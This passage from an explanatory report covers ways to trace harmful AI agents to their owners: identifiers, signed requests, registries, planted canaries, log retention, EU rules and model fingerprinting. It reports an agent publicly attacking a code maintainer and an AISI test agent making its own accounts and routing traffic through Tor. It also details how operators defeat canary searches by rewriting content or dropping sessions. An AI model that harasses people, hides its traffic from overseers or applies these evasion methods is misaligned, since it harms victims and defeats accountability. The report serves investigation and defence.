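The attack on Shambaugh would probably fall into the second class if the operator's account is true. The operator reported answering the agent's questions about comments on its code with "you respond, dont ask me", which is an instruction to reply but not to attack anyone.

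The session record could also help answer a question that Shambaugh left open, which is whether the agent or its operator wrote lines such as "Don't stand down" in the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. The operator claimed not to know when that line had appeared. If the agent added it with its own editing tool, the session record should contain the edit. An intact record with no such edit would point to the operator, because the record would not include changes typed into the file by hand.

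Even a perfect copy of the machine gives an examiner limited evidence. Several leading providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenClaw does not save the exact text the model received before each decision. The same request can also lead to different actions. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An examiner who replays an incident repeatedly can learn how often the model takes an action, but not why it took that action during the incident. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs "cannot guarantee a unique explanation" for the agent's behaviour.

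The researchers tested one version of fast-changing software on one operating system. They did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or measure how long the traces last. Their method also assumes that somebody has already found the machine.

### Identifiers as a remedy

Drones already have a system meant to help identify their owners. Under the US Remote ID rule, most drones that need registration must broadcast a serial number or session code by radio, along with their position, altitude, speed and the time. They also broadcast the position of the control station, or of the take-off point if an older drone uses an add-on module. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast, which does not include the owner's name. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the registry and can give police the name.

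The FAA began full enforcement of Remote ID in March 2024. Compliance is hard to measure with a receiver alone, because receivers pick up only the drones that are broadcasting. The US Government Accountability Office reported that year that many local police forces knew little about the system, and that the FAA had set no timetable for giving them direct access to owner records. Remote ID is of no use in a war or against an attacker, who can leave it off. Its broadcasts are also short-range, so investigators have nothing to look up unless someone nearby recorded them at the time.

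*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one agent's run, a unique identifier. The identifier would be linked to information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created it or that it created. Websites and other services would receive the identifier with each request.

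An attacker could make such an identifier misleading by altering it in transit, forging one in another company's name, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures guard against the first two. Preventing the third requires linking the identifier to each output, so that nobody can copy it from one message and reuse it on another.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates helpers through several AI companies. Each helper's identifier includes the name of the company running it and a link to the original agent. The telephone company stores the identifier with the call record, so police can follow the links back to the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, and that the identifiers might only save them time.

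*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a log in which an agent calls itself Claude. As with the "oai" names at RubyGems, the name alone does not show who was behind the agent.

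### Signed requests

The most advanced technical scheme lets a website check a signature on each request an agent sends. Cloudflare, a company that stands between many websites and their visitors, proposed it as a replacement for names that anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, which works like this:

1. Whoever runs the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
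2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign the name of the website, the address where the public key is, and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If it is valid, the website can log the address and decide how to treat the agent.

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". An agent can drop one address and set up another. The protocol is not designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to help others recognise honest agents.

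Two problems could weaken the signature as evidence. The minimum signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the text, so anyone who observes a signed request could reuse it on the same site until it expires, with a recommended limit of 24 hours. An agent can choose to sign more, including a digest of the text. The second problem arises if a website looks up a key without checking which address published it. The website may then attribute a request to an address that the sender merely claimed. The owner of that address could neither notice nor stop this, so the mistake would make it easy to frame the owner.

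Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the company's first "signed agents". Cloudflare classifies them separately from bots whose owners direct the traffic, because a customer may be directing a signed agent. An investigator can use the signature to identify the company that runs the service, but must rely on that company to identify the customer.

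### Registries and their status

Some proposals would also register the agent's owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-tier scheme from the legal scholar Werbach. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's function, data access, degree of autonomy and responsible deployer, and offers deployers legal protections in return. The European Union already requires registration for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems.

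China has built a national system that hides an agent's owner from the businesses the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that the Ministry of Public Security checks the owner's identity and gives the State Information Center only a reference number, which the Center links to the agent's key. Neither body alone can link an agent to its owner's name. To identify an owner, a legal authority has to compel the Center to disclose the reference number and then the ministry to match it to a name.

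The US standards agency, NIST, is at a much earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a non-binding concept paper on how organisations might identify AI agents and control what they are allowed to do, and asked for comments on a possible project.

| Scheme | Status | Who could name the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Remote ID (US drones) | In force | The FAA |
| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Research proposal | The company running the agent |
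| Signed requests | Working-group draft of 1 September 2026, already in some use | Whoever controls the signing address, if they know |
| China's agent identity layer | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Two agencies together |
| NIST's agent identity work | Concept paper, February 2026 | Not settled |

Meunier and Major intend the draft for signed requests to become a technical standard. It belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, and expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card with their identity, purpose and keys. The card would help to connect an address to an organisation, but operators would supply the information themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)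 judged that it was too early to know whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

### From a harmful message to a named owner

Suppose an agent falsely claims on a review site that a plumber defrauds customers. A rival firm rents the agent from a hosting company, which signs the agent's requests. The plumber's lawyer wants to know who is responsible.

| Step | Record needed | Who has it | How it can fail |
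|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the request behind the post | Signed request, with its time | Review site | The agent did not sign, or the site kept only the text |
| 2. Check the signature | Public key as it was that day | Signing address, or the site's stored copy | The company has replaced the key, or someone reused or stole a signature |
| 3. Identify the hosting company | Ownership of the address | Domain registrar | The address is abandoned, or registered under a false name |
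| 4. Find the customer | Log linking the request to an account | Hosting company | The log has expired, or several customers shared one key |
| 5. Name the account holder | Identity check or payment record | Hosting company or bank | The account is stolen, lent or in a stand-in's name |
| 6. Establish who wanted the post | Session record | Rival firm or hosting company | The record is missing, edited or indeterminate |

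If each of the first five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the lawyer would find the right name in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). The 90% is an assumption made for illustration, and it is probably too high for some steps. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. With a shared key, the fourth step may narrow the search only to a department.

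Some failures are harder to detect than others. If a log is missing, the lawyer knows that the inquiry has stalled. But if someone used a stolen key or a stand-in's account, the inquiry can lead to an innocent person even though every signature is valid. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that investigators not use an identifier as their only or conclusive evidence. In the example, the lawyer should also ask whether the rival firm's own records include the post and whether anyone else had the password.

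The lawyer has the operator's name by the fifth step. The sixth is separate because only the session record can show whether somebody at the firm asked for a false review, gave a vague instruction to improve its ratings, or gave no instruction that explains the post.

### Privacy, theft and refusal

An identifier that lets investigators trace an agent also lets others track it. Websites could record it wherever it appears, as they do with tracking cookies, and build a profile of the person the agent works for. Governments could demand the names of the people behind identifiers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular users. One way to reduce these risks is to require identifiers only in some settings. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them for large financial transactions and for services that contact people, while admitting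 agents without them elsewhere.

China's design handles this differently, because businesses cannot see the owner at all. He and colleagues acknowledge the design's limits. Both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops that state from compelling both. The owner is not told about a trace, and each agency logs only its own half, so no overseer can check the complete trace. Someone defrauded by an anonymous agent also cannot find out who owns it and has to persuade the authorities to open a trace. Two of the paper's four authors work for organisations that help run the system, so the paper is more persuasive about the weaknesses than about the benefits.

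Theft is harder to address. Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them, and in the Chinese system a revoked credential stops working at the next call that requires proof. Neither measure helps when the owner does not know about the theft. They also do not help against a straw owner, a real person paid, coerced or tricked into registering. In that case the trace works as designed but leads to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, as has happened under other real-name rules.

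The most obvious objection is that people who intend harm will not register. Anyone can run OpenClaw with an open-weight model, and MJ Rathbun's operator had already tried to keep any one company from seeing all of the agent's activity. Chan and colleagues reply that services can encourage registration by slowing down or refusing agents without an identifier. That is reasonable for banks and telephone companies, which already check their customers. The same rule would do more harm on an open site such as GitHub, where it would shut out honest volunteers who run their own agents unless registering is free and easy. An agent that passes for a human would also avoid the rule.

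Strict signature requirements would also give power to whoever checks the signatures. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts signed requests as sound technology but objects that Cloudflare's version lets the company decide which agents may use much of the web. The draft standard lets any website check signatures itself, so the objection is more to Cloudflare's market position than to the protocol.

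Registration alone would not solve the problem seen in the British incident. AISI is the kind of operator that would register its agents, but the agent there made its own accounts and sent traffic through Tor. If the agent had controlled its own identifier, it could have omitted the identifier from its traffic. The identifier would have to come from equipment that the agent cannot change, such as the gateway that carries all its outgoing traffic, and the gateway would have to block traffic it could not label. AISI had no such controls in that exercise. Operators who want to hide will not install them either, so investigators also need ways to trace unregistered agents, such as planting signals for them to read.

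## Finding the responsible account with planted signals

If an unregistered agent runs on a hosted model, the model provider may have a record of its owner, because every step the agent takes is a call charged to an account. But the provider cannot tell from its logs alone in which session an agent harassed a stranger or broke into a server, and the victim, who knows what happened and when, cannot see the logs.

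Ruben Chocron and colleagues describe a way to trace an agent to the responsible account in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). An investigator puts a distinctive signal, or canary, into something the agent is about to read. The agent sends what it reads to the model, so the canary appears in the provider's session log, which the provider can search and link to an account. Unlike agent identifiers, the method needs no registration beforehand.

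| Party | Part in the incident | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Suffers the harm | What the agent did or wrote, and when |
| Agent | Reads content, calls the model and acts | Whatever is in its current session |
| Operator | Runs the agent through an account | Who set the goal, though perhaps not that it caused harm |
| Provider | Runs the model | The text of each session and the account behind it |
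| Authority | Investigates, and may be the police or a platform's abuse team | Which canaries it planted, and when the agent read them |

### Plant, request, search, return

1. The authority receives a report, works out what the agent reads, and plants canaries there. It keeps its choice of canaries secret.
2. It notes when the agent read them and adds a margin on either side for queues and inaccurate clocks. It sends each provider the canaries, the time window and the number of matches to require.
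3. Each provider checks the sessions that were active in the window and counts the canaries in their inputs.
4. The provider ranks the sessions with enough matches. It can warn or suspend the accounts itself, or pass the list to the authority for further investigation or legal process.

The time window limits the search to sessions running at that moment, so the work depends on their number rather than the size of the whole log.

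Planting canaries is easiest when the agent accepts messages. If a chatbot is running a romance scam, the authority can take over the victim's side of the conversation and write the canaries into the replies. Chocron and colleagues call this direct injection. If nobody can contact the agent, the authority has to plant canaries where it expects the agent to go next, and set an alarm that records when something reads them. An agent working through a company's staff directory is fairly predictable, unlike one that picks a new kind of target each week. A wrong guess wastes the canary but doesn't incriminate anyone, since nothing reads it.

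### Exact strings and broader traits

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a random identifier, filename or booking code, that the provider can find with a plain text search. Any passage unique within the window works, so the authority may not need to plant anything. Scott Shambaugh's comment rejecting the matplotlib proposal is an example, assuming that MJ Rathbun read it. Providers could have searched for its wording soon afterwards. However, other people's agents might have read the same public page, and the operator had spread the work over several providers.

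The search finds any session that contains the text, which may belong to an innocent person. Someone who doubts an online admirer might paste the whole conversation into a chatbot and ask whether it is a scam, and that session would contain the canary too. On a web page, generating a new string for each visit largely avoids the problem.

Rewording destroys a lexical canary, and this can happen by accident. A voice agent may mishear a reference code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the model sees it. A semantic canary is a trait of the content that survives rewording, such as a caller's habit of giving needlessly precise figures, or a web page organised like a library catalogue. To find one, the provider needs a trained classifier, which can be run on either the session's text or stored records of the model's internal activity.

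Each of these traits appears in many ordinary sessions, so the authority draws k traits at random from a longer list, and the provider reports a session only if it finds at least m of them.

### Choosing how many matches to require

Suppose the authority plants nine signals. Each is present by chance in 10% of unrelated sessions, independently of the others, and the provider checks 100,000 sessions. The chance that an unrelated session shows exactly five of the nine is

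126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.00083

where 126 is the number of ways to pick five signals from nine. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine gives 0.00089, or about 89 false hits. The other columns of this table show how often the search would find the right session if each planted signal independently had a 90% or a 60% chance of surviving.

| Matches required | False hits | Right session found (90% survive) | Right session found (60% survive) |
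|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 89 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 99% | 48% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.3 | 95% | 23% |

If the agent's session is among the 100,000 and signals usually survive, about one in 90 hits under the five-match rule is correct, compared with about three in four under the seven-match rule. But the authority may not know which provider the agent uses. If it asks ten providers of this size, the seven-match rule produces about three false hits in total and at most one true hit.

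Real signals are not independent. A page that reads like a wholesaler's catalogue is also likely to read like a shop, so an unrelated session that shows one of these traits will often show the other. Chocron and colleagues measure the false matches directly instead of assuming independence.

### What the experiments found

They tested the protocol in three settings:

- **Messaging:** 200,000 invented conversations of twelve turns each, written by a small language model, with a list of 30 traits to draw from.
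- **Web:** 10,000 real English web pages to plant signals in and about 200,000 unmarked ones for comparison, with a list of 28 traits.
- **Cyber:** an agent that tries to solve fifteen web-hacking exercises, with the same 28 traits and 300 unmarked sessions, half of them held back for testing.

Exact strings worked almost perfectly against operators who did nothing to remove them. The search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking exercises. When software cleaned up web pages before the model read them, the kinds of string that survived best were in the visible text. Each of these kinds got through more than 60% of the time even after a language model had extracted the content.

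The semantic results below are for five planted traits. In the evasion columns, the operator's software rewrites everything before it reaches the model, with or without access to the list of traits.

| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found, general rewriting | Found, rewriting with the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
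| Messaging | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rates in the last column matter most to a provider with many sessions to search. At those rates, a search of 100,000 unrelated sessions would wrongly match about 1,500 if they were conversations, or 10,600 if they were web sessions. Planting nine traits in a conversation and requiring six to match reduces the false-match rate to 0.20%, or 200 in 100,000, and finds 79.0% of the marked conversations. An abuse team could review 200 sessions, but appearing on that list is poor evidence against any one customer.

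If the authority can reach the agent again, it can plant a new set of traits and keep only the accounts that match both times, which should greatly reduce false matches. With a false-match rate of 0.2% per round, two rounds would leave an average of 0.4 falsely matched accounts in 100,000 if the errors were unrelated. The errors would probably be related, because a customer whose ordinary work resembles the planted traits one day is likely to do similar work the next.

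The detection rates may be somewhat inflated. In the web and cyber tests, marked sessions were longer than unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work with, and neither test included a comparison at matched lengths. The cyber false-match rate is based on 150 sessions, so a single error changes it by 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests used a provider's real logs.

A smaller experiment, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, tested choices of m and k on 200 invented chats with a simple keyword detector. After paraphrasing, requiring two matches found 47.5% of sessions with two planted signals and 78.5% with three. Requiring all three found only 32.0%. The paper concludes that adding a signal helps more than raising the threshold. That is reasonable, but extra signals also create more ways to match by chance. A third signal raises the number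 of possible pairs from one to three, and 200 unmarked chats are too few to show the effect. The detector wrongly matched 14% of the unmarked chats when one match was enough and none when two or more were required. Even with the stricter rule, the test could easily have missed a true false-match rate of 0.5%, which would mean 500 false hits in 100,000 sessions.

### What evasion costs the operator

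General rewriting erases exact strings, so Chocron and colleagues rely on lexical canaries only when the operator isn't hiding. They argue that an operator cannot remove semantic canaries without also damaging what the agent needs to read.

The list of traits can be public, because the operator still has to guess which ones the authority drew. Suppose an operator can reliably erase any 15 of the 30 messaging traits. If the authority planted five and requires three to remain, the operator escapes half the time. If it planted nine and requires four to remain, the operator escapes about 21% of the time, and would have to erase 27 of the 30 to be certain of escaping.

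In practice, rewriting with access to the list worked better on conversations than this suggests, presumably because the software could adapt to the traits it saw. With nine traits planted and four required, the search found 99.4% of marked conversations without evasion and 47% with it. Rewriting also made messages about twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them, which would hamper a scam that depends on remembering a victim's details.

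In the hacking exercises, the agent solved 46% of the unmarked challenges. Rewriting cut its success from 39% to 17% with six traits planted, and from 31% to 9% with seven. But with five, the agent did slightly better with rewriting (25.0%) than without it (21.4%). Those last two figures each come from only 28 sessions, so the experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size.

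An operator who knows the list, k and m can instead abandon every session that shows enough of the traits to count as a match. This defeats the search, but ordinary content has the same traits. In the strictest tests reported, such an operator would have discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. The operator would also have abandoned the marked conversations, so a scammer would stop talking to a victim whose replies carried canaries.

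### Providers, reach and hosted models

The protocol assumes an honest provider. An outsider cannot alter the provider's logs or force a false match, but the provider could leave an embarrassing session off the list. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the company that held the logs was also running the agents. An authority could check a provider's search by running its own agent through an ordinary account and seeing whether the provider finds it. This test would expose a faulty search, but not a provider that conceals one particular session.

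An empty reply proves little, because the agent may have used another provider, its operator may have rewritten the content, or the log may have expired. The protocol also does not require providers to take part.

Reaching the agent with a planted signal is easiest when it keeps coming back, as in a long scam or a campaign of harassment. After a single break-in, the agent may not return, so security teams can place decoys in advance, such as false access keys that an intruder will want to try. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that AI agents pursue their goals so persistently that decoys catch them at least as readily as they catch people. The claim is plausible, but it needs independent testing because Thinkst sells decoys.

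Thinkst also thinks real attackers will almost certainly use models without guard rails. Many of those will be open-weight models that attackers run themselves, so no provider will have logs to search. The BOSSAI operator moved to such models when others refused to attack. The GTG-1002 group did use a hosted model, so the protocol could still help against spies, but it is better suited to careless operators and large-scale fraud. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which a thief may be using.

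### How long the logs last

A canary is useful only while the provider still has the text. OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a session as a violation, however, it can keep the session for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

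These periods are short next to the time that some discoveries took. The researchers who traced the RubyGems flood published their case four months later. Those agents ran for OpenAI itself, whose own run records are a separate matter, but if an ordinary customer had run them and nothing had flagged the sessions, the text would have been gone within about a month. An authority therefore has to contact the provider quickly, even if only to ask it to preserve the log.

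Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's replies, leaving no text to search later. A petty scammer is unlikely to have one, because both companies have to approve these agreements, but someone could steal a key from a customer who does. Anthropic keeps classifier results even under these agreements, so it might know that an account had triggered a warning but be unable to check its conversations for a canary.

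In 2026 the two companies moved somewhat closer to each other. From 9 June, Anthropic required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business. The rule was unpopular, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the company changing course less than three months after the models' launch. The 30-day minimum remains the default, but according to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on the generally available models, for their own internal uses and for a limited time, until a replacement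 is ready.

The replacement changes who holds the evidence. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and automated warnings go to their staff without anyone at Anthropic needing to review them. OpenAI's similar version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), shows its staff the category and severity of the suspected misuse but not the text.

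This arrangement may work well if the customer is a bank and one of its employees misuses an agent, since the bank has a log, a security team and a reason to look. But if the customer is the culprit, investigators would depend on a log that the culprit holds. A provider could in principle search for canaries automatically inside the customer's storage, as it already runs its misuse checks, but neither company describes doing so.

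### Logging and incident reports under the EU AI Act

European law will require longer retention, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

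A scam chatbot or a rented browsing agent will often fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories. Even for high-risk systems, the event log need not include every text the agent read, so it could satisfy Article 12 and still be useless for finding a canary.

The Act also has two duties to report serious incidents:

| Duty | Who must report | To whom | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2026 on paper |
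| Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

The published text of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still gives the 2026 date. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules defining those systems apply.

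Article 55 matters more for the agents in these cases because it covers the companies behind the most capable models. They must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to stay silent. But the report goes to officials, not to the victim, and the company must first learn of the incident, possibly through a canary match.

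### The privacy cost

A canary search examines many people to find one, much like asking a phone company for every handset near a crime scene. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the provider, so the authority never sees the sessions that don't match. They also want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, log those requests for audit, and review each match before acting on it. Anthropic already records its reviewers' access to retained conversations in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. A similar log of canary requests would let an auditor see who requested what.

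Those safeguards don't help the customers whose sessions match by chance. Somebody at the provider may have to read 200 conversations to clear 199 of them. The list of web traits includes religious, medical and gambling pages, so a request built on those traits would tend to falsely match people who had been reading about their faith, health or betting. The authority could leave sensitive traits out of its draw, but the shorter list would be easier to evade. An exact string exposes far fewer people and should be the first choice whenever the operator isn't filtering.

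The method can also identify users who have done nothing wrong. An authority could plant a unique string on a dissident website and use the same request to learn which accounts' agents had visited it. Chocron and colleagues leave it to the provider and the legal process to refuse such requests, which would be weak protection in a country where the government controls both.

The provider has to store every customer's text for weeks so that it can later search a few minutes of it. Instead, the authority could send its strings in advance, and the provider could check live traffic for them and save only the matches. That could work even for accounts with zero retention, but it would give the authority a standing watch list over everyone's sessions.

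## Identifying a model by its fingerprint

When no provider has a log to search, or none agrees to search it, investigators can still try to work out which model an agent was running on. Every model has traits that nobody planted, such as patterns in its parameters or habits in its answers, and modified copies tend to keep them. A trait that sets one model or family apart in this way is a model fingerprint. (A watermark serves the same purpose, but the maker puts it there deliberately.)

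Researchers developed most fingerprinting methods for copyright disputes in which one company suspects another of relabelling its model. A dispute from July 2025 shows how much a fingerprint depends on what it is compared with.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had enlarged the trained model and trained it further instead of starting from random values.

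Their measure uses the attention mechanism, the part of a model that sets how strongly each word influences the others.

1. In every layer, take the four grids of parameters that make up the attention mechanism (query, key, value and output).
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each grid, which measures how widely they spread. Each model now has four curves, with one point per layer.
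3. Rescale every curve to the same average and spread, so that only its shape remains. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curves to fit.
4. Calculate the correlation between corresponding curves. A value of 1 means the same shape, and 0 means no relationship.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with documented parents. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same curves as the original, and a model upcycled from Qwen-1.8B had curves similar to its parent's. This is good evidence that derived models keep their parent's pattern, but it doesn't show that unrelated models lack it.

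Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Decoder, the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware rather than continuing to train another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had referenced open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Using such code has little bearing on the accusation, because code describes how to build a model and doesn't contain its trained parameters.

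The accusers were hard to identify. A TMTPost article by Zhang (2025) describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but the paper lists six names and one shared email address. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub. These problems matter less than they would for a claim based on secret logs, because both models' parameters are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

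### What the accusers should have compared

Unrelated models can score high on this measure too. Rescaling removes each curve's height and size and leaves a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers may well have similar values. Two curves that rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate at close to 1, however much their slopes differ. Companies that use similar architectures and training recipes could end up with similar curves without copying anything. Yoon and colleagues write that the patterns reflect "fundamental architectural characteristics" as well as training history. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so some of Alibaba's own models, which may not share any parameters, came close to the figure in the accusation.

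The comparison set was too narrow to answer this objection. Nine of the 14 models that the paper lists for its experiments are Qwens. Apart from Pangu, the others are OLMoE and three Llamas, one of which is a fine-tuned version of another. That leaves at most three independently trained models from other developers. A sound test would have needed:

- many models that different developers are known to have trained separately, similar to Pangu and Qwen in depth, architecture and age
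- Huawei's earlier models, to show what its own training normally produces
- known upcycled models that had gone through trillions of tokens of further training, to show how often the test misses a real descendant
- a threshold for a match, chosen before anyone calculated Pangu's score

The first group would have to be large. If none of 300 unrelated pairs passes the threshold, the investigators can be 95% confident that the actual false-match rate is below about 1%. Different pairs that include the same model are not independent, so in practice the investigators would need more than 300.

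Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) published a better comparison later that summer in *SoK*. They tested eight fingerprinting methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark they built from seven base models and their modified versions, 149 models in all. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, HonestAGI's measure identified 99.2% of the true derivatives, so it is better than the paper that introduced it could show. However, seven base models make only 21 unrelated pairs, and the rest of the benchmark's unrelated comparisons repeat those pairs with modified versions. The benchmark also lacks upcycled models and very large ones, as Ruichong Zhang (2025) points out in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, and Pangu would be both if the accusation is true.

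Shao and colleagues cite HonestAGI's paper and Ruichong Zhang's as suggesting that "a famous open-source MoE model", presumably Pangu, may derive from Qwen-2.5. A revised version of Zhang's paper lists Pangu only among models "of unclear origin". The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Huawei could probably settle the matter by releasing copies of the model saved early in training, which would show whether it started from random values.

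### With the weights in hand

If an operator ran the model locally, as the BOSSAI operator did, an investigator who seizes the computer has the model's parameters. If the file is an exact copy of a published model, comparing checksums will identify it. If someone has altered the model, the investigator has to compare its parameters with those of published models.

Ruichong Zhang's method is the strongest published so far on LeaFBench, where it separated derived models from unrelated ones without an error. It starts from the vocabulary table, which has a row of numbers for every token the model knows. A copier might shuffle the columns to disguise the table. The method finds the rotation that best carries one model's table onto the other's, then the shuffle closest to that rotation, and scores how well the two agree. The score c can be at most n, the number of columns. If the models are unrelated,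 the rotation is random, and the probability p of a score that high is limited by

ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2

where n! is the number of ways to shuffle n columns. That term corrects for having tried every shuffle.

Zhang tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B by replacing its vocabulary table with a new one, trained for a different set of tokens. Pangu's vocabulary also differs from Qwen's. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 columns, so ln(n!) is about 5,199. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, the score was 94.5 and c²/2 was 4,465, which is below 5,199, so the match was not significant. After 12 billion tokens, the score was 325.9 and c²/2 was 53,105, so p was around 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰.

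That number covers only coincidence between random tables, so nobody should give it to a court as the chance of a mistake. The chance that somebody analysed the wrong file is vastly greater. A match can also have an innocent explanation. Zhang trained four small models, combining two sets of random starting values with two datasets, and only the models with the same starting values matched, regardless of dataset. Two developers who used the same architecture, software and random seed could therefore produce a match without copying, though rival companies are unlikely to do so by accident.

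Someone who copies a model can defeat the quick version of the method by rotating the parameters in a more general way than a shuffle, and the investigator then has to compare the layers one by one. The method also cannot show which of two related models came first, so investigators need release dates or training records for that.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates its probabilities by simulating copies of each model under assumptions about how the developers trained it, then checking whether the two real models resemble each other more than the copies do. Across 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, it identified every pair that was not independent. A second version compares the models' activations (the numbers they compute while processing text). It works even when someone has changed the architecture, and it can identify which component of a model was inherited.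 *AWM* also compares parameters, and is meant to work after continued training, pruning and upcycling.

Activations can serve as fingerprints. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives a model text with and without a contradiction and records how its attention shifts. These shifts cluster by lineage. On LeaFBench, though, REEF, the only activation-based method, did clearly worse than methods that compare parameters. Shao and colleagues think this is because unrelated models produce similar activations on the same text, while their parameters have little in common.

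### With only the answers

Investigators more often have to identify a model running on somebody else's server. Models often give wrong answers when asked what they are, so a model's claim about its maker is about as reliable as the name an agent gives itself. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists a Google model that identified itself as GPT-3, a Microsoft model that identified itself as GPT-4, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models that named DeepMind as its developer.

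LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to up to eight questions, whether or not those answers are true. The investigator sends the questions, and a trained classifier matches the answers to one of 42 known model versions. A useful question gets different answers from different models but the same answer from one model under different settings. Asking when a model was last updated works well because models make up the answer, each in its own way. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time, including when the application gave the model hidden instructions or extra documents. It wrongly labels any model outside the 42 as one of them, but a second version of LLMmap can add new models to the list.

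LLMmap did much worse on LeaFBench, which tests the harder problem of deciding whether a modified model descends from a given source. The table shows results for six of the eight methods. AUC is the chance that a true derivative scores higher than an unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

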